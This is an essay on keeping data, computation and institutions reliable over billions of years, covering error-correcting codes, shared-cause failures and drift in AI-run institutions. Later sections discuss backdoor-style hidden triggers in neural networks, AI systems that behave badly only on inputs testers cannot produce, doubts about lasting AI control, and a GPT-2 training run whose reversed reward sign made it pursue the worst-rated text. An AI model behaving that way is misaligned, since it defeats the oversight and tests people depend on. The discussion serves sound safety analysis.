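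Even a 75% chance that nobody can cause vacuum decay does little to relax the limit. A 1% risk budget then allows up to a 4% chance that someone causes it if it is possible. With 10^11 capable systems, the limit rises only from 10^-22 to 4 × 10^-22 per system per year.

### Outrunning the destruction

Nothing can overtake a bubble that expands at the speed of light, but settlers with a head start might stay ahead of it. Jelle Donders suggested in the comments on Stone's essay that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no single catastrophe could reach them all. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds do not add this way in relativity. Two probes that each leave home at 70% of the speed of light move apart at about 94% of it, as measured from either one. Donders then proposed that survivors might remain as a thin shell at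 the edge of the settled region.

An appendix to *Destroying the universe* calculates how many would survive. Because space is expanding, light that leaves our galaxy now can reach only a limited region. The model measures distance with the expansion factored out and sets the radius of this region to 1. In the simplest version, settlers spread outwards at the speed of light, and any galaxy that will trigger vacuum decay does so as soon as they arrive.

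A bubble that starts at distance x from home can travel a further 1 − x before the expansion of space stops it from reaching anything else. It therefore destroys a galaxy only if the distance from home to the trigger plus the distance from the trigger to that galaxy is at most 1. The trigger points that satisfy this condition fill an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) with home and the galaxy at its foci. For a galaxy at distance y from home, the ellipsoid takes up (1 − y²)/8 of the whole region.

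If the expected number of triggers in the region is N and they occur at random, the ellipsoid contains N(1 − y²)/8 of them on average. The galaxy survives if it contains none, which has probability

exp(−N(1 − y²)/8)

The surviving share is lowest at home, where y is zero, and reaches one at the frontier. Its average over the whole region is about 12/N when N is large.

| Expected triggers, N | Chance of no trigger anywhere | Chance that the home galaxy survives | Average share of galaxies that survives |
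|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 29% | 64% |
| 100 | 4 × 10^-44 | 4 × 10^-6 | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^-435 | 5 × 10^-55 | 1.2% |

The appendix then allows settlers to travel more slowly and galaxies to take some time before they trigger decay. The delay helps the settlers, because the expansion of space leaves a later bubble with less distance to cover. If v is the settlers' speed as a fraction of the speed of light, they outrun the destruction when

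v > exp(−delay ÷ Hubble time)

where the Hubble time, about 14 billion years, measures how fast space expands. If galaxies take a million years to trigger decay, the settlers have to travel at more than 99.993% of the speed of light. If galaxies take a billion years, 93% is enough.

When settlers are fast enough, galaxies near the frontier are within reach of only a few possible triggers. The surviving share then falls in proportion to N^(-1/3), where N is the number of possible triggers, so a thousand times as many triggers reduce it by a factor of ten. When settlers are too slow, bubbles can reach every galaxy they have settled, even at the frontier. The surviving share then falls exponentially with N, to almost nothing when N is large.

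Vacuum decay falls between local and total failure. A bubble may leave distant galaxies untouched, so a civilisation that has spread far enough could survive, but the survivors could never resettle what they lost. For a civilisation confined to the Milky Way, the failure is effectively total. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a bubble would destroy all 10^11 systems within about 100,000 years.

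For a civilisation that spans many galaxies, whoever sets a 1% budget has to say what it limits. In the simplest version of the model, N can be at most 0.01 if the budget limits the chance of any trigger, 0.08 if it limits the chance of losing the home galaxy, and 0.2 if it limits the expected share of galaxies lost. Accepting partial losses raises the limit on N by a factor of only twenty.

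## What redundancy can do against random errors

To last for a billion years, a civilisation has to keep its records and programs intact, but random errors occur in computer memory. A neutron from a cosmic-ray shower can deposit enough charge in a chip to turn a stored 0 into a 1 without damaging the chip. *Cosmic challenge* (Brazil, 2021) describes a Belgian voting machine that gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes in 2003, probably because of a single flipped bit. The number 4,096 is 2^12, so changing the corresponding binary digit of the count from 0 to 1 adds that many votes.

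Redundancy works better against random errors than against any other kind. A modest amount of extra storage brings the calculated chance of losing data to random flips below even the strictest limits in the previous sections.

### Voting and resetting

The simplest protection is to store each bit several times and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which has a chance of about 3p² when p is small. With an odd number N of copies, the smallest majority is m = (N + 1)/2, and the chance of a wrong result is about

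C(N, m) × p^m

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m copies out of N. If p is one in a thousand, three copies give a wrong result about three times in a million, and five copies about once in 100 million. Each further pair of copies multiplies the chance by slightly less than 4p.

Voting alone fails over long periods because errors accumulate. If a bit flips on average five times in a billion years, it is about as likely to be wrong as right at the end of that time, and a majority vote among a thousand such copies does little better than chance.

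The remedy is to reset the copies at regular intervals. The computer takes a vote on each bit and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority, so every interval starts with all the copies alike. An error then becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip within the same interval. For B bits, a flip rate f, a reset interval τ and a horizon T, the expected number of permanent errors is

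B × C(N, m) × (fτ)^m × T/τ

as long as fτ is small. Supercomputers already do something similar. Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024), in *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, describe a "patrol scrubber" in the Barcelona machine MareNostrum 3, which periodically went through the whole memory and checked every location.

### Error-correcting codes

Storing five copies of the data takes five times the storage. An error-correcting code needs much less because each check bit protects many data bits. The simplest check is a *parity bit*, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the parity no longer matches, but the mismatch does not show which bit is wrong.

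Several overlapping parity checks can locate a single flipped bit. The Hamming code for four data bits uses seven positions, with check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, the checks in positions 2 and 4 fail and the first passes. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, so the computer flips the bit in that position back. The code needs three extra bits, whereas keeping three copies of the four data bits would need eight.

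Stronger codes keep valid messages far apart. If any two valid messages differ in at least 2e + 1 places, a message with e errors is still closer to the original than to any other valid message. Ellery and Eiben review the main types of code in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*. BCH codes, one such family, need at most 30 check bits in a block of 1,023 bits to correct any three errors.

Reed–Solomon codes group bits into symbols, so a burst of neighbouring errors may count as one wrong symbol. A version that space agencies recommend for spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols. It can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in unknown positions, or restore up to 32 missing symbols if their positions are known.

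### One petabyte for a billion years

A reader of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra length a petabyte of data would need to keep the chance of an error over a billion years below 1%. Co-author Lukas Finnveden answered with a calculation based on voting and daily resets. He assumed 1.5 × 10^-11 flips per bit per day, a figure for ordinary computer memory that he found on a programmers' forum. A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits, and a billion years is about 3.65 × 10^11 days.

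A single copy of a bit has a 0.4% chance, or exp(−5.5), of never flipping in that time. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the chance of that for one bit on one day is 10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)^3, or about 3.4 × 10^-32. Multiplying by the number of days and the number of bits gives about 10^-4. The table also covers a trillion years and seven copies.

| Copies of each bit | Flips needed on one day | Expected errors in a billion years | Expected errors in a trillion years |
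|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 million | 2 billion |
| 5 | 3 | 10^-4 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 × 10^-15 | 5 × 10^-12 |

Five copies are enough for a billion years, but over a trillion years they leave a nearly 10% chance of a random error. Seven copies reduce that chance to about 5 × 10^-12, or about 5 × 10^-24 per year, which is well below Kent's ceiling of 10^-22. If each of 10^11 star systems kept a seven-copy archive for a billion years, the chance of a random error in at least one of them would be about 0.05%.

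Besides flipped bits, a site can also lose data when somebody drops a drive or deletes a file by mistake, so Finnveden added whole copies of the archive at five sites. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, or about one loss every three years, and that people notice and replace it within a day. The chance that all five are lost on the same day is 10^-15, or about 0.04% over a billion years. With five copies of each bit at each site, there are 25 in total.

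Accidents at the sites now account for more of the risk than flipped bits do. Over a trillion years, the chance of losing all five sites on one day rises to about 31%. A sixth site brings it back down to 0.04%, so the longer horizon requires seven copies at each of six sites, or 42 copies in all.

Error-correcting codes can protect the data with much less storage than full copies. With the BCH code above, a block fails only if at least four of its 1,023 bits flip on the same day. The chance of any such failure in the petabyte over a billion years is about 7 × 10^-9. This is far lower than the chance of failure with five copies, and the code adds only 3% to the storage.

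A code can also protect against site failures. If the archive is split into ten pieces, a Reed–Solomon code can add six check pieces so that any ten of the sixteen are enough to rebuild everything. With one piece at each of sixteen sites, data are lost only if seven sites fail on the same day. The chance of that over a billion years is about 4 × 10^-6. Both codes together need 1.65 times the original storage, instead of 25 times.

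The coded archive has two drawbacks. With five whole copies, one surviving site is enough to restore everything, but the coded archive needs ten, so it is more vulnerable to an event that destroys most sites at once (see the next section). Coded data are also harder to compute with. Finnveden wanted to protect calculations as well as files, and a computer can run the same calculation on five plain copies and take a vote on the results.

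### How often memory fails

With five copies, the expected number of errors rises with the cube of the flip rate and the square of the reset interval, so a flip rate ten times higher gives a thousand times as many errors. Resetting once a month instead of once a day raises the chance of an error in the petabyte over a billion years to about 8.5%, and resetting once a year gives about 13 expected errors. Hourly resets would lower the expected number to 2 × 10^-7, but Finnveden thought that very frequent resets might interfere with normal use and that mistakes in the resetting might become the main source of errors.

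Measured error rates differ widely. Boixaderas and colleagues report 4.5 million corrected errors on MareNostrum 3 over two years. Given the size of its memory, that is about 7 × 10^-12 errors per bit per day, roughly half of Finnveden's figure. A prototype in the same city used mobile-device memory without error correction and logged 25 million errors in much less memory. Its rate was 5.6 × 10^-7 errors per bit per day, about 37,000 times Finnveden's figure.

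The prototype's rate probably includes many repeat counts of the same faulty cells, since its software kept rescanning the memory. Brazil reports 55,000 errors in a year on what appears to be the same machine. If that count excludes repeats, the rate is about 1.2 × 10^-9, still 80 times Finnveden's figure.

Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, count underlying faults, each of which may cause many errors. Chips from one manufacturer had 55 single-bit faults per billion hours of operation, and chips from another had 74. If each chip held 8 gigabits, that is about 2 × 10^-16 faults per bit per day, far below Finnveden's figure.

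Some newer types of memory have much higher error rates. *Analyzing a Two-Tier Disaggregated Memory Protection Scheme Based on Memory Replication* (2025) gives raw rates between 10^-5 and 10^-3 per bit for phase-change and resistive memory, depending on the technology and the time since the last write or refresh. The next table treats these rates as the chance that a copy of a bit is wrong by the daily reset. It shows the smallest odd number of copies that keeps the chance of any error in a petabyte over a billion years below 1%.

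| Basis of the error rate | Errors per bit per day | Copies needed | Chance of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 faults, assuming 8-gigabit chips | 2 × 10^-16 | 3 | 4 × 10^-4 |
| MareNostrum 3 | 7 × 10^-12 | 5 | 10^-5 |
| Finnveden's assumption | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 5 | 10^-4 |
| Prototype, 55,000 errors | 1.2 × 10^-9 | 7 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| Prototype, 25 million errors | 5.6 × 10^-7 | 11 | 4 × 10^-8 |
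| Newer memory, best case | 10^-5 | 13 | 5 × 10^-5 |
| Newer memory, worst case | 10^-3 | 23 | 4 × 10^-3 |

The error rate varies by a factor of about five trillion, but the number of copies needed rises only from three to 23. So although Finnveden took his figure from a forum, a few more copies would compensate even if it were badly wrong.

The kind of fault matters more than the rate, because resetting cannot repair a defective cell. Only about a third of the single-bit faults that Beigi and colleagues recorded were likely to be transient, and the rest were intermittent or potentially permanent. When a cell is defective, someone has to replace the chip before too many other copies fail.

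About 23% of the faults affected more than one bit, so copies of the same bit should be on different chips. With a common code that corrects one wrong bit per word, about 17 to 23 faults per billion chip-hours could still have caused uncorrectable errors. Chipkill, a stronger code that tolerates the failure of an entire chip, would have left no such faults.

MareNostrum 3 used Chipkill and still had 71 uncorrectable errors. If all its errors had been independent and the scrubber had passed once a day, the expected number of uncorrectable errors would have been well below one. Boixaderas and colleagues also found no sign that cosmic rays affected the error rate on either machine, although both were near sea level, where the atmosphere blocks more of them. Many memory errors may therefore come from faulty parts, and these errors fit the formula less well than those caused by stray particles.

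### What the theorems guarantee

Storing data is like sending a message to the future, so Claude Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem applies to it. If each stored bit has an independent chance p of being wrong when someone reads it, the most information it can carry, in bits, is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This limit is called the *capacity*. At any rate below it, codes with long enough blocks can make the chance of error as small as one likes. For p of one in a thousand, the capacity is 0.989, so in principle little more than 1.2% extra storage is enough, whereas voting needed 23 copies at the same error rate. The theorem does not show how to construct these codes, but Forethought notes that the best ones now come close to the limit.

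The theorem also shows that resetting greatly reduces the storage needed over long horizons. At Finnveden's flip rate, a bit that isn't reset for a billion years has a capacity of about 2 × 10^-10, so even a perfect code would need about 4.5 billion times the original storage. With daily resets, the percentage of extra storage doesn't have to grow with the horizon. A longer horizon requires a lower chance of failure at each reset, but longer blocks can provide that at the same percentage.

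Shannon's theorem assumes that encoding and decoding are error-free. Finnveden's archive would take about 3 × 10^27 votes over a billion years. If a single circuit took each vote and wrote the result to all five copies, one mistake would corrupt the bit permanently. To keep the total risk below 1%, the circuit's error rate could be at most about one in 3 × 10^29 votes. If each copy has its own voting circuit, a mistake corrupts only that copy, and the next reset repairs it. Finnveden thought voting errors would be negligible in a design that avoids correlated errors across copies, though it might need somewhat more than five copies.

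John von Neumann studied this problem in the 1950s. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács 1986) reports that he found a way to replace a circuit of n perfect components with one of about n log n unreliable components. Forethought cites this result and later work by Nicholas Pippenger. Its own simple version divides a calculation into parts, runs each part several times on different hardware, and passes on the most common result. Adding hardware lowers the error rate exponentially, so the extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, doubling when the number of operations rises from 10^15 to 10^30.

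This works only if the components are reliable enough to begin with. Suppose a voting circuit takes three independent inputs, each wrong with chance p, and gives the opposite of the majority with chance ε. Its output is wrong with chance

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Now suppose its output and those of similar circuits become the inputs for another round of voting, and so on. If ε is 1%, the chance that any one copy is wrong settles at about 1.03%. About one copy in a hundred is still wrong after each round, but the majority of a large group is almost always right. If ε is above one in six, the errors build up with each round until every copy is as likely to be wrong as right. Other designs have different thresholds.

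Gács points out that von Neumann had to assume the wiring between components was immune to errors. In a large circuit, some wires would also need to be very long, and a longer wire is more likely to fail. Gács wanted to know whether a memory could survive with no protected parts. He considered a row of identical cells, each communicating only with its neighbours and having a small chance of breaking its rule at every step.

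Simple voting does not seem to work in such a row. If each cell copies the majority of itself and its two neighbours, a single wrong cell is corrected, but two adjacent wrong cells keep each other wrong. Gács expected the memory to lose its contents after about 1/p² steps, where p is the chance of an error per cell per step, though nobody had fully proved it. On a flat grid, a simple rule devised by Andrei Toom does work. Each cell takes the majority of itself and its northern and eastern neighbours, which shrinks a patch of errors from its north-eastern corner.

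Gács solved the one-dimensional case with a much more complicated design. Cells form blocks that behave like larger cells, those blocks form still larger blocks, and the structure continually repairs itself. If the error rate per cell is below a threshold, a row of cells built this way can carry out a computation of any size with as low a chance of failure as the designer wants. The extra space and time grow as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

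However, no memory of fixed size can last forever. Gács notes that the time for which n unreliable cells can keep even one bit grows at most exponentially with n. The number of cells therefore has to grow at least with the logarithm of the horizon, much like the number of backup copies in Sandberg and Armstrong's model. Sandberg and Armstrong also suggest having several independent systems to detect and replace lost copies, with a further system to replace any of these that fail, in a tree that grows very slowly.

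Gács' guarantee assumes that, for any k chosen pairs of cell and moment, the chance that errors strike all of them is at most p^k. This permits some dependence between errors, but not a meteor that hits every cell at once. The guarantee also assumes that components work normally again after an error. Gács acknowledged that permanent failures might matter more in practice but had not been studied as generally, and most of the faults in the DDR4 data were not transient. Finnveden's scheme also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware.

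All these methods also require stored values to be discrete. If the voltage in a memory cell drifts from 1.0 to 0.9, the computer can restore it to exactly 1. Machine parts have no fixed set of correct values, which matters if machines have to build their own replacements.

### Copying errors in self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe would fly to another star, mine an asteroid and build copies of itself, which would then fly on. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler brought such probes into the debate over why there is no sign of other civilisations. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) is a recent contribution to the dispute over whether they could work. For a civilisation with a very long horizon, the question is whether errors would accumulate as one generation of probes builds the next.

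Carl Sagan warned that self-replicating probes would evolve in ways their makers could not control. Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, replies that error-correcting codes can make copying errors in the probes' instructions as rare as their makers want, and that the probes need only 23 generations to spread through the Galaxy. If each probe builds two more and keeps working, the population triples every generation and reaches about 9 × 10^10 after 23 generations, or roughly one probe per star.

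Suppose each probe carries a one-petabyte blueprint. Supplying them all means copying about 8 × 10^26 bits, which is fewer than the number of votes in Finnveden's archive over a billion years. Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of one in 10^9 bits as routine in space systems. At that rate, with seven copies of each bit and a vote after each transfer, the expected number of errors in all the blueprints in the Galaxy would be about 3 × 10^-8. Ellery and Eiben are more cautious than Ellery is in a later paper, and allow that coding might only slow evolution down. They also suggest limiting how many generations a probe can produce.

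Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that manufacturing errors can build up "without a single bit being changed" in the computer, so no error-correcting code for the blueprint can prevent them. A slightly inaccurate machine builds a less accurate one, which builds a worse one still. He compares this to ribosomes, the parts of a living cell that make proteins. Ribosomes contain proteins and so help to make other ribosomes. If their accuracy is too low, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins.

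In Kowald's simple model, each generation works 95% as well as the one before. Replication slows as quality falls and stops when quality reaches 10%, after 45 generations. If each generation travels five light years, the probes never get beyond 225 light years from home. They take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

How much quality the probes can afford to lose per generation depends on the number of generations. After Ellery's 23 generations, Kowald's probes would still work 31% as well as the first one and could continue to replicate. But covering the Galaxy in so few generations would require journeys of thousands of light years. At five light years per generation, crossing the Galaxy takes about 20,000 generations, and quality could fall by no more than about 0.01% per generation. A well-coded blueprint could easily survive that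 many copies.

Each new probe is built with the old one's tools, so it can inherit manufacturing errors. A reader of the space blog Centauri Dreams overlooked this in arguing that manufacturing variation does not matter because a probe passes on only its stored instructions. But inherited errors do not have to keep growing. Suppose each generation inherits a fraction a of the previous generation's error and adds a new error b. If a is less than one, the error settles at b/(1 − a). With a of one half and b of 5%, it never exceeds 10%. If a is one or more, the error grows without limit.

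The value of a depends on how the probe checks its work. If it makes each new ruler by copying an old one, it passes on the whole error and adds to it. If it calibrates every ruler against something that does not drift, such as a particular wavelength of light, it inherits almost none of the error. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe whose errors stay bounded, as they do in living cells, but he claims that nobody would want to. Probes that tolerate less accurate parts are smaller and replicate faster, and their makers would care most about getting results from nearby stars within their own lifetimes.

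That claim is about motives, and it does not apply to someone who has already set a limit for the next billion years. It may still apply to whoever builds each later generation, because a less careful factory would save time immediately, while the loss of accuracy might not cause a breakdown for dozens of generations.

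## What defeats redundancy

Finnveden's calculation covers flipped bits and accidents at single sites, both of which strike one copy at a time. It leaves out events that destroy every copy at once. Suppose a store has perfect voting, so that random errors never cause a loss, but each day brings a one in 10^12 chance of a common-cause failure that wipes out all the copies. Over the 3.65 × 10^11 days in a billion years, the chance of survival is

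exp(−10^-12 × 3.65 × 10^11) = exp(−0.365) = 0.69

or 69%. The answer is the same for five copies, seven or a thousand. Over a trillion years the chance of survival falls to about 10^-159.

A daily chance of one in 10^12 corresponds to one event in 2.7 billion years and is only about a third of the rough asteroid risk that Kent discusses. To keep the cumulative failure probability to 1% over a billion years, the designers would have to get the daily chance below about 3 × 10^-14. Extra copies can achieve this only if whatever destroys the others cannot reach them.

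### The beta factor

Engineers have a simple way to include shared causes in a calculation, which Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear plants in 1975. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the similar components with it. If each component fails with chance p, the chance that all N of them fail is about

[(1 − β)p]^N + βp

Suppose a reactor has backup pumps that each fail to start once in a thousand attempts, and β is 5%.

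| Pumps | Chance that all fail, assuming independence | Chance that all fail, with β of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 |
| 2 | 10^-6 | 5.1 × 10^-5 |
| 3 | 10^-9 | 5.0 × 10^-5 |
| 4 | 10^-12 | 5.0 × 10^-5 |

Adding a second pump makes a total loss about 20 times less likely, but adding a third makes little further difference. Engineers commonly use values of β between about 1% and 10%. They get these values from the failure records of similar equipment, or from checklists that score how well the designers have separated the components, for example by using different rooms, manufacturers and maintenance crews.

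If Finnveden's five sites, each with a 0.1% daily chance of losing its copy, had a β of 1%, a single event would destroy all five copies about once every 270 years. The daily chance of 10^-12 in the first example corresponds to a β of one in a billion, and a 1% budget requires a β below 3 × 10^-11. Nobody could estimate such a small fraction from records, because they would have to include tens of billions of lost copies before we could expect one shared loss. Sites on different continents or planets may well have a much lower β than pumps in one building, but any argument for a particular value would have to rely on knowledge of the possible causes.

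The method crudely assumes that a shared cause disables every component, whereas a flood might destroy two sites out of five. More detailed methods use separate fractions for causes that disable two, three or more components. An old value of β can also be wrong after an improvement. If engineers make the pumps ten times less likely to fail independently but leave the shared causes unchanged, β rises from 5% to 34%. An analyst who kept using 5% would underestimate the chance of losing every pump by a factor of seven.

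### Independent programs with the same mistakes

Copies of one program share all its design mistakes. One possible remedy is to have several people write separate programs for the same task and take a majority vote on the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

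Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, only about 130 inputs would have caused more than one to fail.

By their counts, two or more programs in an average group of three would have failed on about 37 inputs, so a majority vote would have failed 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input. Writing separate programs was therefore worthwhile, but it reduced failures much less than multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would predict.

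Some students had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, such as the geometry of three points in a line. The experiment used students and one fairly small task, so its figures may not apply to professional teams. Professional teams would probably still have shared failures, because they would find the same cases hard. A mistake in the specification would be worse, since every program that followed the specification would include it.

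### The Airbus A320 recall

A random error combined with a shared design flaw may have caused a JetBlue Airbus A320 to pitch down suddenly at 35,000 feet in smooth air on 30 October 2025. The plane, flying from Cancún to Newark, lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

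Suspicion fell on the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control surfaces on the tail and wings. JetBlue told the FAA that the second ELAC had caused the nose-down movement and that its mechanics had replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, published a short notice based on early information from the United States, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. It reports that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened during an ELAC switchover.

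On 28 November, after analysing the event, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), identified the weakness in one type of computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104 during a solar flare. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware did not have the weakness, so airlines had to reinstall the older L103+ version on both computers before the next flight, a job of about three hours.

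Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change. The US rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covers 2,007 American aircraft, and the agency thought about 550 of them might need the change.

Investigators have not established that radiation caused the JetBlue event. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued by the European regulator EASA in July 2026, calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The NTSB's account does not mention radiation either, but refers to a concern about the design of the ELAC software and describes the investigation as still under way. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, three passengers suing the companies involved point out that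 the French notice attributes the event to a switchover rather than the Sun. The two explanations may be compatible, because corrupted data could have triggered the switchover. Thales, which makes the computer, says that the computer meets Airbus' specifications and that Thales is not responsible for the software, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. None of these documents explains why L104 was more vulnerable than the previous version.

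If Airbus is right, the case shows how random errors can stop being independent. A second computer protects an aircraft well against a broken circuit in the first, but less well against a weakness in software that both run. A solar flare also raises the error rate in many aircraft during the same hours. The aircraft would not all have pitched down together, because a particle would still have had to corrupt the right data in each one. But a calculation based on the average error rate would have understated the risk during a flare.

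The outcome was mild partly because the first known failure injured people but didn't destroy the aircraft. Airbus could then trace the weakness and return to an older version. An archive that has to last a billion years would likewise need people or machines that can notice a partial failure, understand it, and replace the faulty design everywhere before it causes a total failure.

### Errors that codes cannot see

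An archive only has to stay unchanged, but an institution run by AI systems also has to act, so it must keep learning about the world and adjusting how it responds. Forethought concedes that error correction guarantees only that data stay intact and programs run correctly. Error correction does not stop an AI system's goals from changing as the system correctly processes new information.

Learning could change an institution's values or goals in at least two ways. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and rules of thumb, and if AI systems do too, learning something new might alter a value by accident. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can shift. Suppose an institution has to preserve democracy with one vote per person, and then people learn to copy minds. If the institution decides that every copy is a person, whoever can afford the most copies wins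 the elections. The goal's meaning has changed, even though every archive still holds the original wording. If all branches of the institution learn the same facts and reason in the same way, they will change together, so a vote among them will not reveal the problem.

Forethought proposes several remedies. The institution could store its original judges, as AI systems or emulated human minds, and restart them from that stored state for each difficult question, telling each judge only what it needs to know. It could also give several copies the arguments in different orders and let them compare their conclusions, to check that the order does not determine the answer. Systems that do ordinary work could be reset to a tested state as often as possible. Those that have to remember more would work under supervisors that have learned less and so have had less opportunity to drift.

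The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. Forethought notes that such tests might miss a system that behaves badly only when it sees an input that testers cannot produce but the system can easily recognise, such as the factors of a very large number. Forethought proposes supervising the system whenever such an input appears, or looking for the bad intention directly.

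These measures would help, but they can also fail from common causes. Resetting a system removes what it has learned since the last test and restores any flaw it had at the start. Judges copied from the same original may also share its blind spots. Suppose each of five judges has a 1% chance of misjudging an unprecedented question. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong about once in 100,000 questions. If all five share a tenth of their mistakes, a majority is wrong about once in 1,000. At one such question per century, that is about 10,000 wrong decisions in a billion years. Most of them might be harmless or reversible, but the institution could not rely on the vote to identify the harmful, irreversible ones.

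In the most drastic remedy, Forethought suggests that an institution could refuse to investigate ideas that might change its values, or even halt technological progress. That would remove much of the reason for drift, but the institution might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable, which would also be a total failure.

Forethought thinks it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. This claim is much weaker than the figures for memory errors and falls well short of the confidence that a 1% risk budget requires.

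### Whether correction works for whole systems

Critics in online discussions of AI control argue that redundancy's success in correcting bit errors is weak evidence that it will work in larger systems. Each level of a computer has its own kind of error. Spare copies repair a flipped bit, and checksums (short codes calculated from a message) reveal damage during transmission. Neither detects a malicious program that arrives with every bit intact, so engineers add virus scanners. A neural network can pass all these checks and still contain a hidden trigger planted through its training data. Errors are harder to define at higher levels, and a code can correct only the errors that somebody has defined.

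One critic argues that a controller has to be simpler than the world it controls, so it must leave things out, and a small effect it omits may grow. Closer scrutiny can also miss faults. Boeing came under closer scrutiny after two crashes of one family of aircraft, but in January 2024 another airliner from that family lost a door panel in flight because bolts were missing. Checks can also come too late if a system changes faster than its supervisors can inspect it.

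Others reply that engineers already keep complicated systems running with very low failure rates. Backups can keep cancelling small errors so that they don't build up, and a more intelligent controller should be better at providing this protection. Another reply is that an AI system with the right goals would foresee these dangers and choose a safer way to operate, perhaps by designing an extremely robust successor. The critics answer that aircraft work well partly because their software seldom changes, whereas an AI system that learns and maintains itself would keep changing. They also object that the second reply assumes the AI system is already under control, which is what it is supposed to show.

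The critics are right that the chance of a flipped bit is almost no guide to the chance that a whole institution goes wrong. They also conclude that lasting control is impossible, which does not follow. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air, and a supervisor may likewise be able to ignore most side effects. But the supervisor must know which side effects could lead to a total failure, and nobody has shown how to identify them for a future full of unfamiliar technology.

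### Stopping instead of guessing

A designer who cannot prevent all errors may still be able to make them harmless. One way is a *fail-safe* design, in which a detected fault puts the system into a state that does no damage. Railway engineers have long built signals that turn red when they lose power.

Detecting an error is easier than correcting it, because detection only requires establishing that something is wrong. The BCH code that protected the petabyte in the previous section corrects up to three wrong bits in a block, but four can make it output the wrong message. The same code can instead correct up to two errors and stop when it detects three or four. At Finnveden's flip rate, it would stop about twice in a billion years, and a wrong message could get through only if at least five bits in one block flipped on the same day, which has a probability of about 2 × 10^-17. Accepting those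 two interruptions reduces the chance of an undetected mistake by a factor of more than 100 million.

After each stop, someone has to restore the block from another copy. If the same fault stops every copy and nobody is left to restart them, the stop is a total failure. A saboteur could also cause such a failure by triggering the alarm.

Some systems have no safe state to stop in. An aircraft has to keep flying, so control passes from a faulty computer to another, and the French notice on the JetBlue flight suggests that the trouble came during such a handover. A reactor can stop its chain reaction, but it still needs cooling, which failed at Fukushima. Forethought suggests that an institution whose judges can't settle a question could choose an option that is worse than ideal but definitely not catastrophic. This is a kind of safe stop, if such an option exists and the judges can recognise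 it.

### Keeping the worst outcome far away

A stop depends on detecting the fault, so the effects of undetected faults also matter. Some people worry that a single error could turn an AI system's goal into its opposite. If a program gives good outcomes positive scores and bad ones negative scores, and looks for the highest score, reversing the sign, which computers usually store in a single bit, would make it look for the worst outcome instead.

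Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI describe a similar, small-scale case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. A mistake in a code change reversed the sign of the rating and of a penalty that kept the text natural. The raters were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. The team was asleep during the training and found out only after it had finished.

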